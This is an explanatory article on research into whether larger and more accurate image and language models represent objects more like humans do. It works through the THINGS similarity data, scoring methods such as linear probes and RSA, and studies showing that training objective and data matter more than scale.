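# Whether larger and more capable AI models have more human-like concepts

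## Human concepts, model representations and how their agreement is measured

An AI model that processes photographs or text converts each input into a list of numbers, called a vector, before producing an output. This vector is the model's representation of the input. The rest of the computation treats inputs with nearly identical vectors in nearly the same way, so the distances between vectors indicate which inputs the model treats as alike. People also group things by similarity, and most would put a cat with a dog before putting either with a car. Human-model alignment is the degree to which the two patterns of similarity match. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this sense of "alignment" from the one in AI safety, where it means bringing a system's goals or behaviour into line with human values. A model could match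 human similarity judgements very closely and still ignore its instructions.

Researchers want to know whether alignment in the first sense rises as models gain parameters, training data and benchmark accuracy. One reason to expect this is that people and models learn about the same world. Dogs share a shape and a range of sizes, and certain words tend to occur near the word "dog". A system that predicts photo labels or the next word of a text does better once it has learned such regularities. If the world has only a few compact descriptions, better predictors should converge on them, and people should already hold the same ones because they also have to predict. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the more general claim that many kinds of learner, including humans, settle on the same low-dimensional summaries of the world as their concepts.

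Cognitive scientists have a related reason for this expectation. Language models now do so well on tasks designed for people that one might suppose their representations have largely the same structure as human ones. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) examines this inference. In computer vision, the expectation came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to score image classifiers. A model's accuracy on ImageNet generally predicts how well its representations will work for other tasks. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests whether better classifiers also acquire more human-like concepts.

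However, the argument has a gap, because two systems can make the same predictions from different internal summaries. A classifier trained to tell cats, dogs and cars apart is not rewarded for placing cats nearer to dogs than to cars, though training may produce that arrangement anyway. Checking whether it does requires measuring both human concepts and the model's, then scoring how well they agree.

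### Why similarity judgments count as evidence

Researchers cannot observe a person's concepts directly. They could ask people to rate objects on a list of properties (size, tameness, usefulness) and compute similarities from the ratings, but they would then be deciding in advance which properties matter and how much. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, argue that asking people to judge similarity directly avoids this bias, because the people judging choose and weight the properties themselves, consciously or not. The properties stay hidden, however, and researchers have to infer them afterwards. Researchers can also use brain recordings, but according to Peterson et al. (2018), human similarity judgments carry information that recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, do not; activity there resembles activity in the same region of monkeys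 more than it resembles people's own judgments.

The assumption that similarity can be treated as closeness in a space has had critics since the 1970s. Kriegeskorte and Mur list the main difficulties. Similarity judgments depend on context, so a cat and a dog may seem more alike once a bird is added to the set. They can be asymmetric, as when people judge Korea to be more similar to China than China is to Korea. They can also be intransitive, so that no single set of distances reproduces them. The usual reply is that people stretch and shrink the dimensions of the space to suit the situation, which explains these anomalies while still treating similarity as closeness.

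That reply matters for AI models because most of them assign each image one fixed vector. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities chose the dog, grouping the two vehicles. People shown a picture of a deer as context chose the canoe. When the researchers used the context picture to reweight the model's similarities, its accuracy in predicting human choices rose by up to 15% compared with a version without context. Part of any shortfall in alignment may therefore come from comparing fixed vectors with human judgments that change with context, since a fixed vector can at best match an average over contexts.

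### The THINGS objects and two ways of judging them

Much of the evidence uses one collection of objects, *THINGS* (Hebart, Dickter and colleagues, 2019). The researchers started with a list of about 40,000 English words and two-word expressions and kept the 8,671 nouns that people had rated most concrete, meaning easiest to experience through the senses. They cut these to 3,397 words by hand. Merging synonyms and splitting words with several meanings (the animal bat and the sports bat) gave 3,228 candidate concepts. They then showed online workers one photograph of each concept and asked them to name it. If nearly everyone typed "bird" for a blue jay, the researchers dropped "blue jay". This left 1,854 nameable object categories, for which the team collected 26,107 photographs, at least 12 per category.

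The THINGS list leaves out abstract concepts, people in roles such as doctor or pilot, places one can walk through, extinct and imaginary creatures, and anything a viewer can identify only by reading text on it, such as a newspaper. If a model matches human concepts on THINGS, that shows agreement only on concrete objects that speakers of American English can name from a photograph.

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. These choices are easier to interpret than ratings from 1 to 7, because people can use a rating scale differently and may not be able to say how similar a knife and a table are in absolute terms. The third object also provides some context: people would pair a cat with a dog if the third object were a candelabra, but might not if it were a wolf. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment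 of deep neural networks with humans* (2025) defines the perceived similarity of two images as the probability that people pair them, across many third images.

The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, far more than anyone could collect. The original study, *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), had 1.46 million responses from 5,301 online workers, according to Muttenthaler and colleagues. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) extended the dataset to 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people. Such a small sample is enough because the judgments have a regular structure. An algorithm that gives each object a position on a few dozen dimensions, with similar objects close together, predicts choices on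 unseen triplets nearly as well as the data allow. With the full dataset, the algorithm produced 66 dimensions that people could interpret, such as whether an object is colourful or relates to animals.

The multi-arrangement task also measures how similar people judge items to be. A participant drags pictures around a computer screen so that similar ones lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Each drag changes a picture's distance to every other picture, so the task takes much less effort than rating every pair, which requires 4,950 judgments for 100 items. But a screen has only two dimensions, and a participant who has to fit animals, tools and vehicles into one arrangement will squeeze all the faces into a corner. Kriegeskorte and Mur therefore had participants arrange the whole set first and then smaller subsets, which an algorithm selects to spread out items that were crowded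 together earlier. The final estimate combines all the arrangements. Muttenthaler and colleagues used two such datasets, one with 118 photographs and one with 144, each from 20 participants. These datasets help show whether a result is specific to the odd-one-out task.

### The noise ceiling

Nearly everyone picks the candelabra as the odd one out in *cat, dog, candelabra*, but people disagree about *knife, table, candelabra*. A model gives one answer per triplet, so its score on a triplet cannot exceed the share of people who chose the most popular answer. If 60% of people pick the knife, no model can score above 60% on that triplet.

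The original THINGS study collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 randomly selected triplets to find the average limit on accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues report the resulting noise ceiling as 67.22%, plus or minus 1.04 points. Guessing at random gives 33.3%, so an accuracy of 50% is about halfway between chance and the best possible result. VICE, a statistical model fitted to the human responses, reaches about 64%, or roughly nine tenths of the way. For some analyses, Muttenthaler and colleagues avoid the ceiling by keeping only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly, so that a perfect model would score 100%.

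The ceiling is itself an estimate. Hebart and colleagues put it at 68.91% for the same original data, and at 68.74% and 67.67% for two newer sets of repeated triplets. Differences of this size only matter for models near the ceiling. When the same person judged the same triplet twice, the estimated ceiling rose to 86.34%. That is probably too high, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and participants may have remembered their answer. Even so, much of the apparent noise between people seems to be stable disagreement, with one person attending to material where another attends to use. These datasets therefore measure human concepts as an average over people who do not entirely agree.

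### From vectors to scores

The simplest score uses the model's vectors as they are. Muttenthaler and colleagues measure how close two vectors x and y are by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) and ‖x‖ is the length of the vector. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a triplet there are three pairs. The pair with the highest cosine stays together and the remaining item is the model's odd one out. The zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy is then

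accuracy = (triplets where the model's odd one out is the person's) / (all triplets)

"Zero-shot" means that nobody has fitted anything to human data.

Suppose a model represents each object by two numbers, with cat = (1, 0.3), dog = (0.9, 0.5) and car = (0.3, 1). For cat and dog, the dot product is 1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.05. The lengths are about 1.044 and 1.030, so the cosine is 1.05 / (1.044 × 1.030), or about 0.98. The same steps give about 0.55 for cat and car and 0.72 for dog and car. Cat and dog are the closest pair, so the car is the odd one out. If the person also picked the car, the triplet counts as a match. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per image, but the procedure is the same.

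A model has many layers, each with its own vector for the same image, which complicates the comparison with people. Muttenthaler and colleagues used representations from near the output, where they found better agreement with people than in earlier layers. For conventional ImageNet classifiers, they tried two such layers and reported the better result.

A linear probe allows for the possibility that a model has the right information but in the wrong proportions. It is a matrix W that multiplies every vector before the comparison, so that the similarity of items i and j becomes

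s(i, j) = (W xᵢ) · (W xⱼ)

A softmax function turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. The probability that i and j stay together, leaving k as the odd one out, is

p(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(s(i, j)) + exp(s(i, k)) + exp(s(j, k)))

In the example, if W changes nothing, the three dot products are 1.05, 0.6 and 0.77, and the car is the odd one out with a probability of about 42%. A W that doubles every entry makes the dot products four times larger and raises this to about 67%, which is how the probe expresses that people agree strongly about a triplet. The fitting procedure searches for the W that minimises

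−(1/n) Σ log p(the pair the person left together) + λ ‖W‖²

over n triplets. The last term penalises large entries in W, and λ sets how heavily.

Without a safeguard this would prove little, because for a vector of 1,000 numbers W has a million entries, enough to fit many peculiarities of the training objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore divided the objects, and not just the triplets, into a training group and a test group. They discarded every triplet that mixed the two, which left about 433,000 triplets for fitting and 54,000 for testing. A high score on the test triplets means that W works for objects that were not used to fit it. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) uses a slightly more flexible version, Wx + b, which can also shift all the vectors by a constant.

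Multi-arrangement data consist of distances between pairs and call for a different score. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts from two tables, one with the model's similarity for every pair of items and one with the human similarity for the same pairs. The score is the correlation between them:

RSA = ρ(m, h)

where m and h list the n(n − 1)/2 entries of the two tables in the same order. Muttenthaler and colleagues use Spearman's ρ, which compares only the ranks. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations for comparisons between models and brain data because there is usually no reason to think that the two sets of distances relate to each other in a straight line. Something is lost, though. If people put the similarity of cat and dog at 0.9, dog and car at 0.2 and cat and car at 0.1, the ranks match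 those of the toy model exactly and ρ is 1, even though the model makes a dog and a car far more alike than people do.

Studdiford and colleagues score language models by Procrustes R². They place the objects in two spaces with the same number of dimensions, one for people and one for the model, and then rotate, shift and rescale the model's points to lie as close as possible to the human ones. The score is the share of the human variation that this accounts for:

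R² = 1 − (residual SSE / human SSE)

The residual SSE is the sum of squared distances between each human point and the fitted model point, and the human SSE is the spread of the human points around their average. A value of 1 means that the fitted model points match the human points exactly. Rotation and uniform rescaling preserve the relative distances between a model's points, so this procedure is much stricter than a linear probe, which can stretch one direction and flatten another.

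Both spaces in that study came from answers to questions. The researchers took 128 of the THINGS objects and put about 35,000 questions to each of 77 openly available models, of the form "which item is most similar to x: y or z?" From the answers they computed a 30-dimensional map for each model. They said they used answers instead of internal vectors because there is no agreed way to decide which part of a language model holds its knowledge of objects, and because giving people and models nearly the same test makes the comparison fairer. The tests still differed in that people had judged photographs, while the language models received words.

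Shah and colleagues call this kind of assumption, which connects something measurable in a model to something measurable in people, a "linking hypothesis". Similarities computed from a model's internal vectors depend on the choice of layer and distance measure, and outside researchers cannot compute them for commercial models whose developers do not release the internals. Prompting avoids both problems, but its results depend on the wording, and a model may fail for reasons unrelated to its concepts, such as writing an explanation when the question calls for one word. The choice of judgment and measure can change the apparent trend with scale, so any report of an alignment score should state the method used.

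### Presence, recoverability and weight

"Does the model have the human concept?" can mean at least three things, and the scores above answer different ones.

A concept is present in a representation if the representation contains the information that defines it, in any form. This is a weak requirement. A person can tell from a photograph that it shows an animal, so the raw pixels must contain that information, but no one would say the image file has the concept of an animal.

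A concept is linearly recoverable if a linear map can extract it. Nili and colleagues describe linear decoding of brain activity as a test of what information a simple readout could use. Linear probes serve the same purpose for AI models. Muttenthaler and colleagues also used linear regression on the model's vectors to try to predict each object's position on the 45 dimensions that VICE finds in human judgments. A failure in either test does not prove that the concept is absent, because a non-linear readout might still find it. Muttenthaler and colleagues list the lack of a non-linear test as a limitation of their study.

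The third thing is weight, or how much a concept contributes to overall similarity compared with everything else the model represents. Suppose that in the toy model the first number stands for being an animal and the second for size. Now let W double the second number and leave the first alone. The vectors become (1, 0.6), (0.9, 1) and (0.3, 2), and the dot products are 1.5 for cat and dog, 1.5 for cat and car, and 2.27 for dog and car. The cat is now the odd one out, with a probability of about 52%. No information has appeared or disappeared, and anyone could still read off which of the three are animals. What has changed is that size now counts for more. (With cosines, which ignore the length of the vectors, the car would remain the odd one out even after the stretch. Small technical choices can decide a triplet.)

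Zero-shot accuracy, RSA on untouched vectors and Procrustes R² all depend on how heavily a model weights each feature. A model can represent every human concept perfectly well and still score badly on them if much of its vector encodes texture, background or lighting that people ignore when they judge objects. A linear probe can largely correct wrong weights. But it is fitted to human choices, which show it which directions people care about, so a high probe score partly reflects W rather than the model alone. When a model scores low without a probe and high with one, it is reasonable to conclude that it has concepts like ours in a linearly accessible form but weights them differently. If it scores low with the probe too, different weights don't fully explain the disagreement, at least as far as linear methods can tell.

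This matters considerably for the expectation that better predictors acquire human concepts. Good prediction may well require a model to represent which things are animals. It is much less obvious that the model must give that fact the same importance as people do when they sort pictures, because the importance presumably reflects human purposes as well as the structure of the world. The weight people give to different aspects of similarity also changes with the task. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026) separates three such aspects: looking alike, being the same kind of thing and occurring in the same setting. The standard odd-one-out instruction instead leaves participants to decide how much each aspect counts.

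### What "larger" and "more capable" mean

The word "scale" covers several quantities that usually rise together. Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model. Training data is counted in images or, for text, in tokens (words and pieces of words). Training compute is the amount of calculation spent on training. It grows with both model size and training data, since a bigger model needs more calculation per example and more examples need more in total. Models with equal parameter counts can also differ in width, the length of their vectors. Studdiford and colleagues record parameters, training tokens and several widths separately, for models of between 100 million and 42 billion parameters.

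Capability, as distinct from size, means performance on benchmarks. For image models this has often been ImageNet accuracy, and for language models it is scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A better design can raise capability without adding parameters, and a poorly trained large model can score below a small one. Benchmarks also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. By 2022 the best image models outperformed the best individual people on ImageNet by some metrics, so further gains there may be weak evidence of how well a model represents objects in general.

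Most studies in this field compare models that other people have already trained and published. This lets researchers compare a wide range of models without training their own, but a correlation across such a collection is weak evidence about what scale does. For example, an older family of models with 10 to 100 million parameters might all have an odd-one-out accuracy of 45%, and a newer family with 1 to 10 billion might all have 55%. Size and alignment would then correlate strongly across the whole collection, even though size makes no difference within either family. The gap might come entirely from the more varied data used to train the newer family. Conversely, the largest models might happen to use a training objective that lowers alignment, which would hide a real benefit of size. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that the models in their comparison of parameter counts come from different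 sources, with different objectives and settings, and that only models within a family are directly comparable.

Statistical adjustment helps to some extent. Studdiford and colleagues first test each property of their language models separately, then enter the properties together in a regression, which estimates the contribution of each with the others held fixed. But regression can only separate properties that vary independently in the sample. If nearly all the large models also had more data and more instruction tuning (further training that teaches a language model to follow requests), the sample contains little information about the effect of size alone.

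A controlled series works better because its models differ in only one respect. Muttenthaler and colleagues assembled some from existing models: one set with the same architecture and different training objectives, and another with the same objective and different architectures. Shah and colleagues regard such contrasts as necessary for a match between model and human to have explanatory value, since a good fit in a single model shows only that such a fit is possible. Capability is harder to study this way because an experimenter can choose a model's number of parameters, but its benchmark accuracy results from training. Whatever raised the accuracy may also have directly changed the similarities between the model's representations.

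## Image models: accuracy and size against human similarity judgments

Until 2022, comparisons between image models and human similarity judgments covered only a few models each. Peterson et al. used five networks, and Roads and Love (2021) used twelve. Samples of that size can't separate the effect of a network's size from the effects of its training data and objective. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared 78 models. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy or more parameters did not have clearly more human-like similarities, but the training objective and training data made a large difference. They posted the study in 2022 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, so its models are now several generations old. Later researchers have repeated parts of it with newer models.

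### The models and the human data

Of the 78 models, 53 are classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-category version of ImageNet. Four more classifiers were trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, and three on EcoSet, a photo collection designed to resemble what people encounter. Seven are self-supervised models, which learned from ImageNet photographs without using the labels. Ten are image-text models, which learned to match pictures to their captions. Eight of these are versions of OpenAI's CLIP, and the other two are Google's ALIGN and BASIC-L. The last model is ViT-G/14, the largest vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) available at the time. Google trained it to classify images from JFT-3B, a private collection of about three billion images in roughly 30,000 categories.

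The human data were the original 1.46 million THINGS responses and the two multi-arrangement sets from Cichy and colleagues (2019) and King and colleagues (2019). Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted their linear probes only to THINGS triplets. The same probes also improved the models' match with human judgments on the multi-arrangement pictures, so they had learned something more general than how to answer odd-one-out questions.

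### Accuracy and parameter count

The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy was r = 0.099, so one score accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other (r²). With linear probes, the correlation was 0.222, so the share was about 5%.

Better ImageNet classifiers are also better at finding an odd one out when a dataset's creators have already decided which things belong together, which suggests that odd-one-out questions are not simply a poor test for image models. The researchers checked this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures whose 100 categories fall into 20 broader classes. They made 50,000 triplets with two pictures from one broad class and one from another, and counted the picture from the other class as the right answer. The correlation between accuracy on this task and ImageNet accuracy was 0.70. In a THINGS triplet, however, all three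 objects come from different categories, and the person judging has to decide which relation between them counts.

A few models from the study show how poorly ImageNet accuracy predicts a model's match with human similarity judgments. The last column gives the share of the distance from chance to the noise ceiling that the probed score covers.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Probed odd-one-out accuracy | Chance to ceiling |
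|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet-1K | 56.5% | 53.8% | 61% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet-1K | 71.6% | 55.9% | 66% |
| EfficientNet B7 | ImageNet-1K | 84.1% | 52.4% | 56% |
| CLIP RN50 | image-text pairs | 73.3% | 59.9% | 78% |
| BASIC-L | image-text pairs and JFT | 89.5% | 61.2% | 82% |
| ViT-G/14 | JFT-3B | 89.0% | 61.2% | 82% |

EfficientNet B7 classifies ImageNet photographs far more accurately than the much older AlexNet but matches human similarity judgments slightly less well. CLIP RN50 is about as accurate as VGG-16 but scores four points higher on the human triplets. The overall correlation is weak because it combines different groups of models. Models trained on very large datasets score high on both measures, but some of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers are among the least human-like.

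Parameter count didn't predict alignment either. The cleanest comparison is between three ResNets, a common type of image network, that Kornblith and colleagues trained with similar settings. At 50, 101 and 152 layers, their ImageNet accuracy is 76.9%, 78.6% and 79.3%, while their probed scores are 56.1%, 56.0% and 56.0%. In another set of ResNets, from a different source, the probed score falls from 55.3% at 34 layers to 50.7% at 152. Depth is probably not the cause, because the 50-layer network in this set has the same architecture as the one in the first, yet it scores four points higher on ImageNet and more than two points lower on the human triplets. The way it was trained seems to have raised accuracy and lowered alignment.

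Among the ten image-text models, by contrast, those with higher ImageNet accuracy matched people less well without probes. With probes, the correlation between accuracy and match to people became slightly positive. This suggests that the more accurate models still contain the information people use but give it less weight in their raw vectors. Four of the CLIP models are ResNets of increasing size, trained on the same data with the same objective, and their probed scores rise steadily from 59.9% to 60.4%, 60.9% and 61.1%. This is the best evidence in the study that size helps, but the total gain is 1.2 points. The three CLIP vision transformers all score between 60.5% and 60.7% with probes, although their ImageNet accuracy ranges from 76% to 84%.

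Results from the multi-arrangement task were similar. ImageNet accuracy was unrelated to alignment among ImageNet models and negatively related to it among image-text models, so the finding doesn't depend on the odd-one-out format. It does concern judgments about different objects. (When people judge how closely a distorted picture resembles the original, the intermediate layers of small networks agree with them best.)

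### Training objective and training data

Changing the objective had a much larger effect than changing the size. Eleven of the 78 models are ResNet-50s that Kornblith and colleagues trained on ImageNet, varying the loss function (the formula that measures the network's errors during training) or related settings. Their ImageNet accuracies all lie between 76.9% and 78.2%, but their zero-shot odd-one-out accuracies differ more. A network trained with label smoothing, which trains it to assign a little probability to the wrong categories, scored 45.8%, while one trained with a cosine softmax, which classifies by the angle between vectors, scored 52.8%.

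Linear probes narrowed some of these differences but not all. With a probe, the cosine-softmax network reached 56.7% and a network trained to minimise squared error reached 49.9%. That 6.8-point difference is about six times the gain from the smallest CLIP ResNet to the largest.

The self-supervised models also share the ResNet-50 architecture. Five of them were trained to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph, such as two different crops. Two of the five, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, add a contrastive objective, which pushes the vectors of different photographs apart. The three non-contrastive models, Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, were more accurate on ImageNet, at 72–75% against 66–70%. The order reversed on the human triplets, where SimCLR and MoCo-v2 scored 47.3% and 47.9% zero-shot, and Barlow Twins and SwAV scored 42.4% and 42.3%. With a probe, the contrastive models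 still led, at about 56% against 50–52% for the other three. One of the remaining two self-supervised models learned to reassemble shuffled pieces of a picture, and the other learned to recognise how far a picture had been rotated. Both did poorly on ImageNet and scored just under 40% on the triplets without a probe.

EcoSet was built in the hope that more natural training images would bring models closer to human perception, but models trained on it matched people less well than ImageNet models with the same architecture, and probes helped them less. AlexNet, for example, reached 53.8% with a probe when trained on ImageNet and 51.3% when trained on EcoSet.

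Larger and broader training sets helped some models. Moving from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K raised the probed score of a small vision transformer from 48.3% to 56.6% and that of a medium-sized one from 50.5% to 56.5%, but a large one stayed at about 51%. The image-text models and ViT-G/14 did better still, with probed scores of about 60% or more. ViT-G/14 learned from category labels without captions, so captions can't be necessary for reaching that level. These eleven models all had very large and varied training sets. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not train models to separate the effects of the number of images, their variety and the kind of label, so the comparison can't show which matters most.

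The advantage of these eleven models is clearest on triplets where people almost all agree. ImageNet classifiers and self-supervised models gave a different answer from people on 10–30% of such triplets, while the image-text models and ViT-G/14 made almost no errors. However, uncertainty across triplets did not correlate strongly with human uncertainty for any of the 78 models, including these eleven.

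### Would more scale close the gap?

With a linear probe, the models trained on very large datasets scored 60–61.5%, which is 79–83% of the way from chance to the noise ceiling. VICE, which was fitted directly to the human responses, scored about 64%.

The comparison with VICE is a little unfair to the image models. VICE doesn't use pixels and can only make predictions for objects in the triplets it was fitted to, whereas a probe has to work for new objects. This harder task may explain some of the three-point gap between them. The gap is much larger without probes. The biggest CLIP transformer scores 46.7%, which is 39% of the way to the ceiling, and ViT-G/14 scores 53.9%, which is 61% of the way.

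Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that scaling alone is unlikely to produce models whose concepts match human ones. They based this mainly on the image-text models, whose probed scores are nearly the same although their training sets range from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. The largest CLIP ResNet, at the low end of that range, scores 61.1%, and BASIC-L, at the high end, scores 61.2%.

This is suggestive, but it rests on few models. Only ten of the 78 are image-text models, and eight of those ten come from one developer and one training set. CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC-L also differ in architecture, size and caption quality. Noisier captions could have held back the models with the most data, hiding a real benefit of more images. Nobody trained the same network once on 400 million images and once on 6.6 billion from the same source, which would test the inference more directly.

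The CLIP ResNets allow a rough calculation for size instead of data. Each takes about four times as much computation to run as the one before, and the average gain per step is just under 0.4 points. At that rate, reaching VICE's 64% would take seven or eight more steps, or about 40,000 times as much computation per image. It may take even more, because the last step added only 0.2 points. Greater size might eventually close the gap, but on this evidence it would be a very inefficient way to do it.

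*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* provides some of the missing evidence. It reports THINGS scores for newer models, both zero-shot, with their vectors unchanged, and after fitting a linear map. The fitting method differs slightly from the earlier study's, so small differences between the two studies mean little. SigLIP, Google's image-text model similar to CLIP, scored 43.2% zero-shot in its base version and 44.2% in a considerably larger one, rising to 61.5% and 61.7% after fitting. DINOv2, a self-supervised model from Meta trained on a much larger collection than ImageNet, scored 51.2% zero-shot and 60.5% after fitting. These scores differ only modestly from the best of 2022.

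The same researchers also trained three vision transformers on ImageNet that differ only in size, a controlled comparison that the earlier collection mostly lacked. Zero-shot accuracy was 39.3% for the small model, 34.9% for the medium one and 34.8% for the large one, the last two barely above chance. A linear map raised these scores to 50.0%, 45.5% and 44.4%, respectively. Yet the large model had learned the ImageNet categories very well. On separate triplets in which two of the three pictures shared a category, its choice matched the majority human choice 93.7% of the time, more often than any other model in the study before fine-tuning. This repeats the contrast between CIFAR-100 and THINGS. The series shows that size alone can make the match with human judgments worse on a fixed and fairly small dataset. ImageNet has only about 1.4 million photographs, and a large transformer might organise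 its concepts differently if trained on more.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* includes a second experiment, using a method called AligNet, that lifts the restriction to linear maps. The researchers used the larger SigLIP, with its fitted map, to imitate human judgments on ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures. They then adjusted all the weights of other models to reproduce those answers, which can change a representation in ways that no linear map can. This raised the base version of SigLIP, already a strong model, by only one point, from 61.5% with the linear map to 62.5%, the best result in the study.

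The large ImageNet transformer rose from 44.4% to 60.8%, but the teacher supplied a great deal of new information, so the gain doesn't prove that the model already had human-like concepts. The source of that information also mattered, since the base SigLIP reached only 46.4% with the same teacher when it wasn't fitted to human judgments. This supports the 2022 study's suggestion that substantial improvement may need another form of supervision. After AligNet training, the larger transformers also scored slightly higher than the small one, so size may help once the training signal contains the relations people care about.

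Any single fixed map may also be too rigid. Born and colleagues found that a fixed map improved DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised transformer, but adjusting similarities to a context picture worked better still. THINGS triplets have no context picture, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap on THINGS this rigidity could explain.

### How far to trust the probed scores

The most favourable scores in this literature all come from fitting a map to human choices, and two later studies raise problems with this method. *THINGS* triplets consist of randomly chosen objects, so they mostly test broad distinctions, such as animal versus tool, and fitting a map to them may not preserve finer distinctions within a category. According to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), a map fitted only to maximise agreement with human choices on these triplets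 can make the representation less useful for other tasks. A higher score may therefore mean that a representation is closer to people's on broad categories but worse elsewhere.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the best probed score identifies the right model. They fitted 20 image models to 4.5 million THINGS judgments. In each simulation, they used one fitted model to generate artificial answers with as much random variation as real people show. They then fitted all 20 models from scratch to these answers and checked which predicted them best. Even with millions of triplets, the model that had generated the answers came first in fewer than 80% of the simulations, and adding more data did not raise that figure. The errors systematically favoured some models over others, mainly because fitting reshapes each model's similarities,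 which can make quite different models look alike.

This weakens any ranking of models whose probed scores are within about a point of each other, such as CLIP, BASIC-L and ViT-G/14. It also means that the flat trend among the largest models is partly a product of the method, since a flexible map may erase real differences due to scale. Zero-shot scores don't have this problem, and they are even more weakly related to ImageNet accuracy, but they depend on the weights that a probe corrects.

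### Evidence from newer systems

SigLIP and DINOv2 date from 2023, and the systems of 2025 and 2026 are far more capable. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* includes a test of two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a new set of odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. The Gemini models matched these judgments about as well as the better image models did, or slightly better, but clearly less well than the much smaller models that had gone through AligNet training.

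In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can understand what a model has learned. They extracted individual features from six vision transformers, showed participants pictures that strongly activate a feature, and asked them to click where the feature would appear in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance, the features of an ordinary ImageNet classifier scored 86, those of CLIP and DINOv3 about 80, and those of SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. Performance on other tasks did not predict how understandable a model's features were, whereas agreement with people on broad categories did. Six models are too few to establish a correlation firmly, but the results do not suggest that more capable image models have concepts people find more familiar.

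*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) covers 45 models, including commercial systems that accept both pictures and text. CLIP, first released in 2021, was still the best image encoder on a semantic odd-one-out test, while DINOv2 was best on colour similarity but ranked in the middle on meaning. Seven openly available vision-language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, did no better on the semantic test than guessing by position. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the human observers, but a trial-by-trial comparison found that 30 of those 34 shared fewer of people's errors than people share with one another. The four exceptions were closed commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. Other models were as accurate as these four but made less human-like errors, so accuracy alone can't explain the similarity.

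## Why training objective and data shape a model's similarities

A model's ImageNet accuracy can rise without the model's similarities becoming more human-like, because many arrangements of the same concepts produce the same labels. The arrangement a model learns depends on what its training objective rewards besides correct answers, and on the images, labels and captions it learns from.

### Equal accuracy, different similarities

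Suppose two models sort pictures into cats, dogs, cars and lorries, and each gives all pictures of one kind the same vector.

| | Orthogonal code | Clustered code |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2.24, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 2.24, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0, 0) |
| Car | (0, 0, 2.24, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 1) |
| Lorry | (0, 0, 0, 2.24) | (0, 0, 1, 2) |

All eight vectors have the same length. To label a picture, each model takes the dot product of the picture's vector with each label's vector and picks the label with the highest score. For a picture of a cat, the orthogonal model gets 5 for "cat" and 0 for everything else. The clustered model gets 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for the two vehicles. Both models answer "cat", and the other three kinds work the same way, so both are 100% accurate.

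In the orthogonal code, every pair of vectors is at right angles, with a cosine of 0. Cat is as similar to lorry as it is to dog, and the similarities don't single out an odd one out in the triplet *cat, dog, car*. In the clustered code, the cosine is 0.8 for cat and dog and 0 for cat and car, so the model picks car, as people would. Swapping the clustered code's vectors for dog and lorry gives a third model, which pairs cats with lorries and is just as accurate as the other two.

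Training continues to change a model even after it gets the labels right. Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. When a softmax turns the scores above into probabilities, the orthogonal model gives "cat" 98% and the clustered model only 72%, because "dog" scores nearly as high. Doubling every number in the clustered model would also bring it to 98%. But training usually penalises large weights, so the model can gain confidence with a smaller penalty by moving the categories apart. Training to predict labels therefore works against the similarity that people report between cats and dogs.

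### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, observed this tendency in real classifiers. They trained 480 networks of three types on seven image collections, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and continued long after the networks labelled practically all the training pictures correctly. In this late phase, the vectors of pictures with the same label drew together around their average. The averages of the different categories moved towards equal lengths and equal angles. With C categories, and after subtracting the overall average, the cosine between any two of them approaches

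cos = −1 / (C − 1)

This value is −0.33 for four categories and −0.001 for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Equally spaced categories cannot be further apart than this. Subtracting the overall average from the orthogonal code above produces exactly this arrangement. Papyan and colleagues called the process neural collapse. A fully collapsed network is no more likely to confuse a cat with a dog than with a lorry.

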